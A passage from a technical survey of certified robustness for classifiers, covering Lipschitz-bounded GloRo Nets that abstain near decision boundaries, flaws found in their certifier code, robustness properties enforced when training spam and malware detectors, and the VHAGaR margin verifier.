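The classifier has to decide when to refuse without searching the neighbourhood of each input. It does this with Lipschitz bounds. Let $K_i$ be an upper limit on how much the score of class $i$ can change per unit of input change, and let $c$ be the class with the highest score at $x$. Within radius $r$, the score of $c$ can fall by at most $K_c r$, and the score of a rival $i$ can rise by at most $K_i r$. The rival therefore gains at most $(K_i+K_c)r$ on $c$. Adding this amount to each rival's score and taking the maximum gives the refusal score:

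$$s_\bot(x)=\max_{i\ne c}\bigl\{s_i(x)+(K_i+K_c)\,r\bigr\}$$

The classifier answers $c$ if $s_c(x)>s_\bot(x)$ and refuses otherwise.

The maximum covers all rivals because the runner-up is not always the first class that could overtake the top score. For example, three classes might have scores 5, 3 and 2 and bounds 1, 1 and 6. For $r=0.4$, the second class could reach $3+0.8=3.8$ and the third $2+2.8=4.8$. Both are below 5, so the classifier answers. For $r=0.5$, the third class could reach 5.5, so the classifier refuses, although the second could reach only 4.

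An answer other than $\bot$ is always locally robust. Suppose that $s_c(x)>s_\bot(x)$ and that $x'$ is within $r$ of $x$. For every rival $i$,

$$s_i(x')\le s_i(x)+K_i r\le s_\bot(x)-K_c r<s_c(x)-K_c r\le s_c(x')$$

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz bounds, the second uses the definition of $s_\bot$, and the third uses the fact that the classifier answered. So class $c$ still has the highest score at $x'$.

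In the example classifier, the score of A is $x$ and the score of B is always 0, so $K_A=1$ and $K_B=0$. For a positive input, the refusal score is $0+r$, and the classifier answers A if $x>r$. For a negative input, the refusal score is $x+r$, and it answers B if $x<-r$. So it answers only the inputs with $|x|>r$. With $r=0.4$, these are exactly the locally robust inputs except 0.4 itself, which is robust because A wins the tie at 0.

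### Keeping different answers apart

Refusing at radius $r$ is more cautious than the global rule requires. Leino and colleagues show that computing the refusal score with $r/2$ is enough. Every answer is then locally robust at radius $r/2$, so by their midpoint argument for locally robust points, inputs with different answers are more than $r$ apart.

The midpoint does not have to be a realistic input. The midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog may be only a blur, but the network can still score it, and the Lipschitz bounds hold there too.

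For $r=0.4$, the example classifier now refuses only when $|x|\le 0.2$. Every input it labels A is above 0.2 and every input it labels B is below −0.2, so the two groups are more than 0.4 apart. Refusing at the full radius would separate them by more than 0.8 but would double the number of refusals.

The global rule suits a user who receives inputs that may already have been altered, because the user does not need to know the original. If the classifier would have answered A for the original, it answers either A or $\bot$ after any change of at most $r$.

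### Training with a label that is always wrong

An ordinary network that refuses in this way would refuse nearly every input, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the Lipschitz bounds small. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the example of a standard image classifier whose margin falls from 10.2 to zero when the input changes by about 0.07. A network with bounded layers has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

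Leino and colleagues therefore include $\bot$ in training as a label that is never correct. Training then penalizes the network unless its answer is both right and certified. For the input 0.3 in the example classifier, with true class A and a training radius of 0.4, the scores of A and B are 0.3 and 0, which gives A a probability of 0.57. Including $\bot$ at a score of 0.4 lowers the probability of A to 0.35 and gives $\bot$ 0.39. The lower probability of A increases the loss, so training tends to move the boundary away from this input. Multiplying all the scores by the same number would not prevent the refusal, because the bounds would grow by the same factor.

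Leino and colleagues also tried a loss with two terms, one for correct answers and one for how much $\bot$ changes the probabilities. This raised the share of test inputs that the network both classified correctly and certified.

GloRo Nets calculate $K_i$ by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, then multiplying these factors together. The bound depends only on the network's weights, so it can be computed once after training, and certifying each new input then takes a single run of the network. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, whereas Reluplex needed more than ten hours to prove one score tolerance around one ACAS Xu input. The two results are not equivalent, because Reluplex analyses the network it is given exactly, apart from rounding, while the GloRo check works well only on networks trained for it.

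### Why stable inputs are sometimes refused

The proof guarantees that every answer is stable, but a bound that is too large makes the network refuse some stable inputs.

The refusal rule is stricter than necessary partly because it assumes that the winning score falls as fast as possible while a rival's rises as fast as possible. In the earlier example with scores $11x$ and $10x$, the bounds on their rates of change are 11 and 10, so with $r=0.4$ the classifier refuses until $|x|$ exceeds 8.4. Leino and colleagues offer a tighter version that directly bounds how fast the difference between two scores can change, which lowers this limit to 0.4.

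Multiplying the layers' factors causes a different kind of slack. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every difference unchanged, but the product of their largest factors is 4, so the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be.

A separate bound around each input can be tighter, since a network may be much flatter there than at its steepest point, but it takes more computation for every input. Leino and colleagues prove that local bounds are unnecessary in principle, because whenever such bounds certify a finite set of inputs, some other classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with one global bound. They construct it by placing the boundary halfway between the nearest inputs with different labels and using the distance from the boundary as the score. For the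 five training points from Izza and Marques-Silva, this puts the boundary at 0.55, midway between 0.4 and 0.7, and certifies all five at any radius below 0.15. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

In practice, it only partly succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had a global bound of 15.8 on its rate of change. A search found an actual rate of 11.0 somewhere in the input space, but an average of only 3.7 around the test images. If the true global limit were 11.0 and the network could use it, the share of images both correctly classified and certified would rise from 58 to 64 percent.

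### Verified robust accuracy, from 2021 to 2026

The usual measure of such networks is the fraction of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at radius $r$. Leino and colleagues call this verified robust accuracy, and later papers often call it certified robust accuracy.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The best-known GloRo result is for handwritten digits (MNIST) with $r=1.58$. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, a change of this size shifts each pixel by about 14 of 255 brightness levels. The network classified 97.0 percent of the unaltered digits correctly and reached a verified robust accuracy of 62.8 percent, the "63%" of the 2021 paper. Among the earlier methods in the comparison that give a deterministic guarantee, the best had reached 47.9 percent.

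The true share of digits with correct and stable labels is probably higher than 62.8 percent. The network classified 81.9 percent of the digits correctly and kept those labels under a standard attack. The true share is therefore between 62.8 and 81.9 percent, and the network may refuse up to 19 of every 100 digits even though their labels are correct and stable.

Randomized smoothing reached 59.1 percent on the same task with a probabilistic guarantee. This method also abstains. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives no answer when the votes are too close to establish a winner. More samples can settle such a case, whereas a GloRo Net's refusal depends only on the input, the network and $r$.

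Since 2021, certification based on Lipschitz bounds has improved considerably on harder images. The table compares networks on CIFAR-10 at $r=36/255$ (about 0.141). BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and the newest network comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

| Network | Year | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
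|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo Net | 2021 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt with generated training images | 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% |

LipNeXt avoids most of the slack from multiplying the layers' factors. It uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them, and its other operations never increase distances. Each layer's factor is therefore 1, and so is the product. The training loss is based on the same idea as the refusal score. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, the loss extends GloRo's method by requiring a large radius mainly against the rival that is close.

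Extra data explains part of the progress. With generated training images, BRONet also rises to 78.3 percent in the comparison by Hu and colleagues. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters classifies 57.0 percent of images correctly and also certifies 41.2 percent at the same radius. At $r=1$, a separately trained network certifies only 22.4 percent.

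The CIFAR-10 radius is also very small. It allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values in the image to change by about two thirds of a level each. Although the certified share is higher on CIFAR-10 (81.7 percent) than on MNIST at radius 1.58 (62.8 percent), the guarantee for each certified image is much weaker.

### How much does the classifier still answer?

A classifier can satisfy the global rule by always refusing, so knowing that it satisfies the rule is of little use without also knowing its coverage, the share of relevant inputs it answers. If inputs to the example classifier are spread evenly between −3 and 3 and $r=0.4$, coverage is 93 percent when it refuses within $r/2$ of the boundary, 87 percent when it refuses within $r$, and zero when it refuses within 3.

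Verified robust accuracy counts every refusal as a failure, so a classifier that always refuses scores zero. But the metric doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. A value of 60 percent could come from a classifier that answers 60 percent of inputs and is always right, or from one that answers every input and is wrong 40 percent of the time. The difference matters a lot to a user who has a person ready to handle the refusals.

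*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports both quantities for networks trained by the GloRo method. The last column shows the difference between the two quantities.

| Images | $r$ | Coverage | Correct and certified | Wrong but certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 4.11% |
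| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 10.17% |

On CIFAR-10, the network refuses to classify more than half of the images, and about 22 percent of the answers it gives are wrong. Refusing near the boundary does not remove errors on images far from it. These networks are fairly simple, and their CIFAR-10 accuracy without any refusals is only 57.7 percent, so the figures are weak evidence of what LipNeXt would achieve.

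The 2021 result on MNIST also implies an upper limit on coverage at $r=1.58$. The network misclassified 3.0 percent of the unaltered test digits, so at most 3.0 percent can be wrong but certified. Another 62.8 percent are correct and certified, so coverage is at most 65.8 percent and the network refuses at least a third of unaltered digits.

### Pushing an input into refusal

The global rule allows an attacker to turn an answer into a refusal. The example classifier, with $r=0.4$ and refusal at $|x|\le 0.2$, answers A at 0.5. An attacker who moves the input by 0.4, to 0.1, gets $\bot$.

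No threshold can entirely prevent small input changes from switching the output between an answer and a refusal. If the refusal output $\bot$ counts as a third label, the chain argument applies again, so some answered inputs must lie arbitrarily close to refused ones.

But a classifier can identify the answers that an attacker cannot turn into refusals. Suppose it refuses at radius $r/2$ and the attacker can change the input by up to $r$. If the input also passes the refusal test at radius $1.5r$, its lead over each rival is more than $1.5r(K_i+K_c)$. The attacker can reduce that lead by at most $r(K_i+K_c)$, so it stays above the $0.5r(K_i+K_c)$ needed for an answer. In the example, the inputs with $|x|>0.6$ pass this second test, which is 80 percent of inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3. The second test doesn't require running the network again.

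A digit certified at $r=1.58$ keeps its label in the underlying classifier after any change up to that size, but a GloRo Net that applies its refusal test at 1.58 may still refuse the altered digit. The verified robust accuracy of 62.8 percent is therefore the share of digits for which the network, when attacked, provably gives either the right answer or none. To guarantee the right answer, the original digit would have to pass the test at twice the radius.

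The harm from a forced refusal depends on how the system handles it. If a person reviews refused photographs, an attacker can waste that person's time. If a malware filter lets refused files through, an attacker can get malware past it by forcing a refusal. A collision avoidance system cannot leave an aircraft without an advisory for long. Whoever deploys the classifier has to choose a safe response to $\bot$, and the robustness guarantee does not cover that choice.

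### When the bound itself is wrong

A Lipschitz bound that is too small makes the guarantee false, while one that is too large only causes extra refusals. If the example classifier used 0.9 instead of 1 for $K_A$, with a refusal radius of 0.4, it would answer whenever $|x|>0.36$. It would certify the input 0.38, although a change of 0.4 would move it to −0.02, where the label is B.

Leino and colleagues estimate each layer's largest stretching factor by the power method, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the layer's matrix and then by the transposed matrix. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most, and the method measures the stretching there. The layer can't stretch any vector by more than the true maximum, so the estimate approaches that maximum from below. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the right direction,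 the method may not find the maximum. Running it for a long time usually makes the error small but doesn't guarantee a safe bound.

Tobler and colleagues also found errors in the published code. The code added a small constant to the length of each vector to avoid dividing by zero, which made the estimates far too low for layers with very small weights. They exploited this with an MNIST network that had no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The code then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42 percent at $r=1.58$, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

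Another error was that the code certified an input at every radius when all its scores were equal. In the example classifier, this would certify the input 0, which lies exactly on the boundary.

Their replacement is a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. It calculates the stretching factors by Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. The method starts with the layer's matrix $M_0$ and repeatedly multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose:

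$$M_{k+1}=M_k^{\top}M_k,\qquad \text{largest factor of } M_0\ \le\ \|M_n\|_F^{\,1/2^n}$$

Here $\|M_n\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the matrix's largest stretching factor. Each multiplication squares the largest factor, so taking the root at the end gives a bound for the original layer. The root also shrinks the overestimate. For a layer with 128 neurons, the bound can be up to 11.3 times too large with no iterations, but only about 0.1 percent too large after eleven, apart from rounding. The certifier uses exact fractions, and when it rounds them to save time, it adds the largest possible rounding error to the bound. Dafny checks the code against its specification, but the proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

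Computing the safe bounds takes much longer. On a 2021 laptop, it took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, about 20 minutes for Fashion-MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, mainly because its images have about four times as many input values. This happens once per network, and each answer then takes about 8 milliseconds to certify. The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that most networks add at each neuron), which excludes the convolutional networks used for the 2021 results.

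On the same networks, the verified certifier certified only 0.02 percentage points fewer MNIST digits and 0.30 points fewer CIFAR-10 images than the original code. This suggests that the 2021 accuracy figures are roughly right, since Leino and colleagues trained their networks normally and ran the power method until it converged. The errors matter most when a user downloads a network from someone who may have chosen its weights to fool the certifier. Tobler and colleagues consider the original code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

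Even the formally verified certifier does not account for rounding in the deployed network, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples in which its certificates fail as a result. Someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To fix this, Murray keeps the Lipschitz bound for the network in exact arithmetic and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. Rounding matters for the newest networks too, because Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with 16-bit numbers, which round much more coarsely than the usual 32-bit ones.

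## Security classifiers: score and confidence rules enforced during training

GloRo Nets limit how far the pixels of an image may move, which makes sense if the change must go unnoticed by a person. But nobody looks at the bytes of a program before running it, so a malware author can change any number of them as long as the program still works. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, therefore consider small-radius guarantees unrealistic for malware.

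In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote robustness rules for this kind of adversary and trained classifiers to obey them. Building the rules into training is useful because ordinary training often produces networks that lack the desired properties, as *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) notes, and a verifier can then only report the failure.

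### Distance as the attacker's cost

A spam account detector uses features such as account age and the share of posts with links. A spammer can delete links in a minute, but has to wait for an account to age or buy an older one. The rules therefore define a set $J$ of features that are easy to change. Two inputs count as close if they agree on every feature outside $J$, however much the features in $J$ differ.

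Malware features also vary in how hard they are to change. Gimenez and colleagues note that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically, while removing a statically imported function requires the source code, which someone who rents malware may not have. Choosing $J$ therefore requires a judgement about what attackers can change, and the guarantee becomes worthless if a new tool makes a hard-to-change feature easy to change.

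The direction of the change also matters, because a spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail, not the reverse. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) finds the same pattern in malware detection, bot detection, insurance claims and financial fraud. A rule that also keeps benign inputs classified as benign restricts the classifier to prevent an attack that hardly anyone attempts. An exception would be an attacker who wants false alarms, for example to get a rival's account suspended.

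### The five properties

These detectors compute a single score $s(x)$ and report an input as malicious if its score is at least zero. The confidence that the input is malicious is $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$. This is the example classifier, where A is "malicious" and B, whose score is always 0, is "benign". Each property below must hold for all pairs $x,x'$.

| Property | Pairs it compares | What it requires |
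|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | $x_j\le x'_j$ for a chosen feature $j$, all others equal | $s(x)\le s(x')$ |
| Stability | equal outside $J$ | $\lvert s(x)-s(x')\rvert\le t$ |
| High confidence | equal outside $J$, and $p(x)\ge\tau$ | $p(x')\ge 0.5$ |
| Redundancy | equal outside any one of the groups $J_1,\dots,J_M$, and $p(x)\ge\tau$ | $p(x')\ge 0.5$ |
| Small neighbourhood | $\lvert x_i-x'_i\rvert\le r\sigma_i$ for every feature $i$ | $\lvert s(x)-s(x')\rvert\le c\,r$ |

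Stability limits how much the score can change when the chosen features change. We can split the example classifier's input into $x=u+v$, where $u$ is hard to change and lies between −2.5 and 2.5, and $v$ is easy to change and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Changing $v$ can move the score by at most 1, so stability holds with $t=1$.

The high-confidence rule is the asymmetric confidence rule applied in one direction only, protecting confident detections but not confident benign verdicts. In the example, a detection remains a detection under every change to $v$ if its score is at least 1, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.73. Stability with tolerance $t$ implies the high-confidence rule with $\tau=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The required margin is $t$ instead of $2t$ because the benign score is fixed at zero. The converse is false because the high-confidence rule allows a score to fall from 5 to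 0.1. The high-confidence rule inspired the one that Athavale and colleagues later proposed for neural networks.

Redundancy is a weaker requirement for detectors that rely on several kinds of evidence that attackers can easily change. A confident detection must hold under any change within one group of features, so an attacker must alter at least two groups to escape detection. If $v$ is the sum of two features, each between −0.25 and 0.25 and each in its own group, redundancy protects detections with a score of 0.5 or more, half the score needed when the attacker can change both features.

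The small-neighbourhood property is a score tolerance with $t=cr$ in which every feature may change slightly. Dividing each feature's change by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ puts days, counts and percentages on a common scale. The property is suited to modelling measurement noise or an attacker who can adjust every feature slightly.

### When borderline detections need no exemption

The chain argument still applies when only changes from malicious to benign matter, but it fails if the attacker cannot take every step in the chain. If an attacker can only increase $x$ in the example classifier, every detected input stays detected, including one exactly at 0, so the rule needs neither a tolerance nor a threshold.

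Gimenez and colleagues build malware detectors on this idea. They write $P\preceq P'$ if the attacker's tools can turn program $P$ into $P'$, and call a detector robust if it detects $P'$ whenever it detects $P$. A detector is robust if the attacker can only increase its features and its score never falls when a feature increases. The number of sections in a program is a suitable feature because sections are easy to add and hard to remove automatically. The share of a given letter in the program's readable text is unsuitable because adding other text lowers it.

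They picked 40 features that are hard to reduce and compared them with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. For each detector, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that it had correctly identified. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Features | Detector | AUC | Samples that resisted every attack |
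|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen | boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen | monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen | neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen | monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| EMBER | boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |

Monotonicity did not protect the classifier on EMBER, where the attacker can lower many of the features. On the 40 chosen features, it gives a proof of robustness but lowers AUC by 16 to 21 points. The ordinary network also resisted every attack tried, with an AUC of 89.9 percent, so most of the practical benefit here seems to come from the features. However, the proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried, provided the assumptions about the attacker's tools are right.

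Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one after a suitable transformation of its features. The proof sorts inputs by the scores of an existing robust detector, so it provides no way to find one. Their practical version, ERDALT, learns the transformation from examples of attacks. It reached an AUC of 93.0 percent on EMBER and resisted 96.0 percent of attacks, but it gives no guarantee against attacks unlike the examples it learned from.

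Most features that are easy to change can be raised or lowered. A spammer, for example, can add links as easily as delete them. If every detection had to survive any change to such features, two accounts that differ only in their links would always need the same label, so links could never affect the decision. The confidence threshold avoids this by applying the requirement only to high-confidence detections. Easily changed features may still determine the label in borderline cases.

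### Finding and repairing counterexamples

Chen and colleagues use an ensemble of logic rules as the classifier. Each rule has conditions, such as "the account is younger than 30 days", and a value that it adds to the score when the conditions hold. For example, a made-up spam detector with two rules might start with a score of −1, add 1.5 if the account is new, and add 2 if most of the account's posts contain links. In this example, links are the only feature that is cheap for an attacker to change.

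| Account | Score | Confidence that it is spam |
|---|---|---|
| new, with links | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| new, without links | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| old, with links | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| old, without links | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The verifier searches for two inputs that break a property. Every condition is either true or false, so there are finitely many combinations, and the search can be written as an integer linear program, a standard type of problem with good solvers. With $\tau=0.7$, it finds that the old account with links is detected at a confidence of 0.73 but is no longer detected once the links are deleted.

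A component called the fixer then changes the classifier so that this pair no longer breaks the property. In the example, it could reduce the value of the link rule from 2 to 1.8. The old account with links now scores 0.8, which is a confidence of 0.69, so the property no longer applies to it. The new account with links scores 2.3 and is still detected when the links are removed. The verifier searches again, and the loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample is left. Computer scientists call this kind of loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Another component, the booster, adds rules so that the classifier can fit the data better, and the fixer enforces the properties on the enlarged ensemble.

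The repair in the example changed no labels, and the old spammer can still evade detection by deleting links. The detector satisfies the high-confidence rule only because it now assigns that account lower confidence. A stability rule is harder to satisfy by lowering confidence. With $t=0.5$, the link rule can add at most 0.5 to the score, so the old account with links falls to −0.5 and the detector misses it even without an attack.

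The small-neighbourhood property causes a different problem for logic rules, because their scores move in jumps. In the example, the scores of accounts aged 29 and 31 days differ by 1.5, and any radius that lets an account cross the 30-day line allows the full jump. The booster can reduce the jump by replacing the single rule with three, at 20, 30 and 40 days, each worth 0.5. If $r$ allows a change of five days, a pair of accounts can straddle only one of these lines, so their scores differ by at most 0.5.

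### The cost in detections and false alarms

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on three security datasets: websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers, Twitter spam accounts, and spam links posted on Twitter. They compared these classifiers with models trained using XGBoost, a widely used method for training ensembles of decision trees. The XGBoost models satisfied none of the properties. They describe the effect of enforcing the properties on performance as modest, whether they enforced one or several at once.

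The Twitter account classifier that satisfies all five has a true positive rate 5.4 percent lower than the baseline and a false positive rate 0.1 percent higher. If these are percentage points, the classifier misses about 54 more of every 1,000 spam accounts and wrongly flags one more of every 1,000 legitimate ones. On a site with 100 legitimate accounts for every spam account, it would produce about 100 extra false alarms for every 54 extra misses, even though the false positive rate changed much less. These figures don't measure the benefit, which is the number of spammers who would have evaded XGBoost by changing a cheap feature.

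### Neural networks and existing tree ensembles

Logic rules are easy to verify but poorly suited to images. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) trains neural networks to satisfy monotonicity, stability and the small-neighbourhood tolerance. Each network has a large part that computes intermediate values, and two much simpler models that set a lower and an upper limit for each value. The network clips any value outside its limits before a linear function turns the values into a score.

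The verifier can then ignore the large part and check the property for all values within the limits. If it proves that no violation is possible for those values, none is possible in the real network. The method can be too strict, because it also forbids violations that the large part would never produce. As with logic rules, training searches for a violating pair, but here it adds a penalty that grows while the violation persists. A last phase adjusts the weights until the solver proves that no violating pair remains. This proof was obtained for all the networks in the experiments.

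One experiment tested SMiLE on telling handwritten zeros from other digits. At a radius of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, it got 97.57 percent of 1,000 test images right with a certified label, and at 0.1 it got 90.57 percent. The second figure is weak because only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a network that always answers "not zero" with a score of −2 would reach about 90 percent, and its score would never change. CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies each image separately, reached 99.0 percent at the same radius, but it took 11.2 seconds to classify and certify the images, compared with 0.03 seconds for SMiLE.

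Francobaldi and colleagues also limited how much a person's race could change the scores in datasets on reoffending, law school admission and crime rates. This is the stability property with race as the only feature in $J$. Their networks were more accurate than those of CertiFair, a competing method without a full guarantee. They did not test spam or malware, so it is unclear how much these guarantees would reduce a neural network's performance in Chen and colleagues' setting.

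An operator who already has a tree ensemble can measure how far it is from satisfying stability. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called XCount. The thresholds in the trees divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score. XCount estimates, within a stated error at a stated confidence, how many regions have a partner that differs only in chosen features and whose score differs by more than $t$. In the spam example with $t=1.5$, all four kinds of account have such a partner at first, and none do once the link rule is worth 1.5.

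In tests of XCount on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees, regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, lowered the count. This may be an easy way to improve a detector, but it proves nothing unless the count reaches zero. The count also gives every region equal weight, whether many real accounts fall into it or none.

### A detection just above the threshold

The high-confidence rule gives no guarantee for a detection with confidence between 0.5 and $\tau$, though such a detection may still be very hard to evade. In the repaired spam detector, the new account without links scores 0.5, and the spammer cannot evade detection by changing its links, since adding them only raises the score. The old account with links scores 0.8 but evades detection once the spammer removes the links. An operator who sorts borderline cases by confidence would therefore wrongly rank the old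 account's detection as the harder one to evade.

Checking one account directly is much easier than proving the rule for all inputs. The operator holds fixed the features that are hard for a spammer to change, then searches for values of the easily changed features that bring the score below zero. If no such values exist, the detection is as safe against those changes as a confident one. If some do, the verdict depends on evidence the spammer can remove, and the operator might send the account to a reviewer or ask for proof of identity.

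The rule also implies that if the detector labels an account benign, no version of that account that differs only in cheap features would have been detected with confidence $\tau$ or more. A spammer who escaped detection by changing cheap features must therefore have started below $\tau$. In the example with $\tau=0.7$, the old account with links is such a case.

Pfrommer and colleagues offer a different guarantee for borderline detections, which gives each one its own radius. The score in their networks is a convex function $g$ of some transformed features $\varphi(x)$. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slope at one point limits how quickly the score can reach zero anywhere. For a detected input $x$, the label is safe against any change smaller than

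$$r(x)=\frac{g(\varphi(x))}{K_\varphi\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|}$$

where $K_\varphi$ is a Lipschitz bound for the transformation and the size of the slope is measured in the norm that matches the chosen distance. In the example classifier, the slope and $K_\varphi$ are both 1, so a detection at 0.1 gets a radius of 0.1, exactly its distance from the boundary. Benign inputs get no such radius, because a convex score can rise much faster than its tangent.

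Pfrommer and colleagues point out that methods built for attackers who only add features cannot handle changes to existing ones. Their radius covers such changes, but only small ones, and a malware author can make larger ones. A detection with a radius of 0.1 is therefore safe from an attacker who can move the input by 0.05, but the radius guarantees nothing against one who can completely rewrite the features that are easy to change.

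## VHAGaR: finding the smallest margin at which labels are stable

Chen and colleagues choose a confidence threshold and then train a classifier to satisfy it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead start with a trained network and ask which margin threshold it satisfies. Given a class and a kind of perturbation, their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest margin at which the label is always stable. They compare this to going from checking local robustness at a given radius to finding the largest radius that passes.

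### The definition and its targeted version

Let $N(x)$ be the set of inputs that the perturbation can produce from $x$. This may be every input within $r$ of $x$, or every slightly brighter copy of a photograph. For a class $c$ and a margin threshold $m$, the rule is

$$\forall x,\ \forall x'\in N(x):\ \mathrm{label}(x)=c\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{margin}(x)\ge m\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{label}(x')=c$$

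The margin requirement applies only to the original input, while the altered input has to keep the label, however narrowly. If the rule holds for one threshold, it also holds for every higher one, because fewer inputs have to satisfy it. So each class has a cut-off $m^*$, above which the rule holds and below which it fails.

In the example classifier with $r=0.4$, an input labelled A has margin $x$ and can move down to $x-0.4$. It keeps its label if $x\ge 0.4$, so $m^*=r=0.4$. For class B, the rule holds at every margin above 0.4 but fails at exactly 0.4, because an input at −0.4 can move to 0, where the tie goes to A. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen count ties as failures and add the computer's smallest numerical step to the largest margin that fails.

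A designer might accept a perturbation that changes a label from dog to cat, but not one that changes it from dog to truck. The targeted version of the rule therefore forbids only a switch to one named class $d$, replacing the last condition with $\mathrm{label}(x')\ne d$. Each target has its own cut-off, and the untargeted cut-off is the largest of them. For one classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), a 5×5 black square near the centre could not change the label from 5 to 4 if the margin was above 2, but ruling out a switch from 5 to 0 required a margin above 13.

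### Searching for the worst input

The rule is a statement about every input in a continuous space, which standard optimisation software cannot accept as a constraint. VHAGaR therefore searches for the input with the largest margin whose label the perturbation can still change:

$$\max_{x,x'}\ \mathrm{margin}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{label}(x)=c,\quad x'\in N(x),\quad \mathrm{label}(x')=d$$

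It solves one such problem for each target class. Each is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. As in the global check of a score tolerance, the program contains two copies of the network, one for $x$ and one for $x'$. Each ReLU gets a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If the input $z$ of the ReLU lies between known limits $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $y$ must satisfy

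$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a)$$

These constraints force $y=z$ when $a=1$ and $y=0$ when $a=0$. The program therefore describes the ReLU exactly, but solving time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

The solver maintains a lower and an upper bound on $m^*$. When it finds an input whose label changes, that input's margin is a lower bound. Ruling out part of the search space may reduce the upper bound. A user can stop the search at any time, and $m^*$ will lie between the two bounds, up to the numerical step.

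### Dependencies between the two copies

The two copies receive almost the same input, so the values of many of their neurons are related. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4×4 image in which the perturbation blackens one pixel. Only one of the four neurons in the first layer receives that pixel. The other three have identical values in both copies, so each can share one 0/1 variable with its counterpart. The fourth neuron has a positive weight on the blackened pixel, so its value cannot be higher in the second copy. VHAGaR carries such orderings into later layers and reverses them where a weight is negative.

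When this gives no answer, VHAGaR may solve a smaller optimisation problem to check whether a neuron's output in one copy is always at least as large as the same neuron's output in the other. If it misses a dependency, the search takes longer but the bounds remain valid.

The following figures are averages over pairs of classes, for a 3×3 black square near the centre of a digit. Without dependencies, the program ran for the full three hours and had only narrowed the cut-off to between 4 and 24 percent of the largest possible margin. With dependencies, it found a cut-off of 9 percent in under a minute.

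### An attack that also chooses the image

VHAGaR searches for both an image and a perturbation that changes the network's label for it, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack starts with a given image. VHAGaR begins with 10,000 inputs from a dataset and from random noise, with margins ranging from low to high. It then adjusts the images and their perturbations together, raising the margins of the originals while pushing the perturbed versions towards the target class. In a small demonstration, six inputs with starting margins from 1 to 6 all ended at a margin of 2, the true cut-off.

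Each success is a real input whose label changes, so its margin is a valid lower bound. The solver can then skip every part of the search space that contains only smaller margins. VHAGaR also records which ReLUs are active in more than 95 percent of the successful inputs and passes those settings to the solver as hints to try first.

With both additions, VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than the plain mixed-integer program. On a network with 540 neurons, VHAGaR's bounds met after 72 seconds, while the plain program's were still far apart after ten minutes.

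### Turning a 2 into a 3

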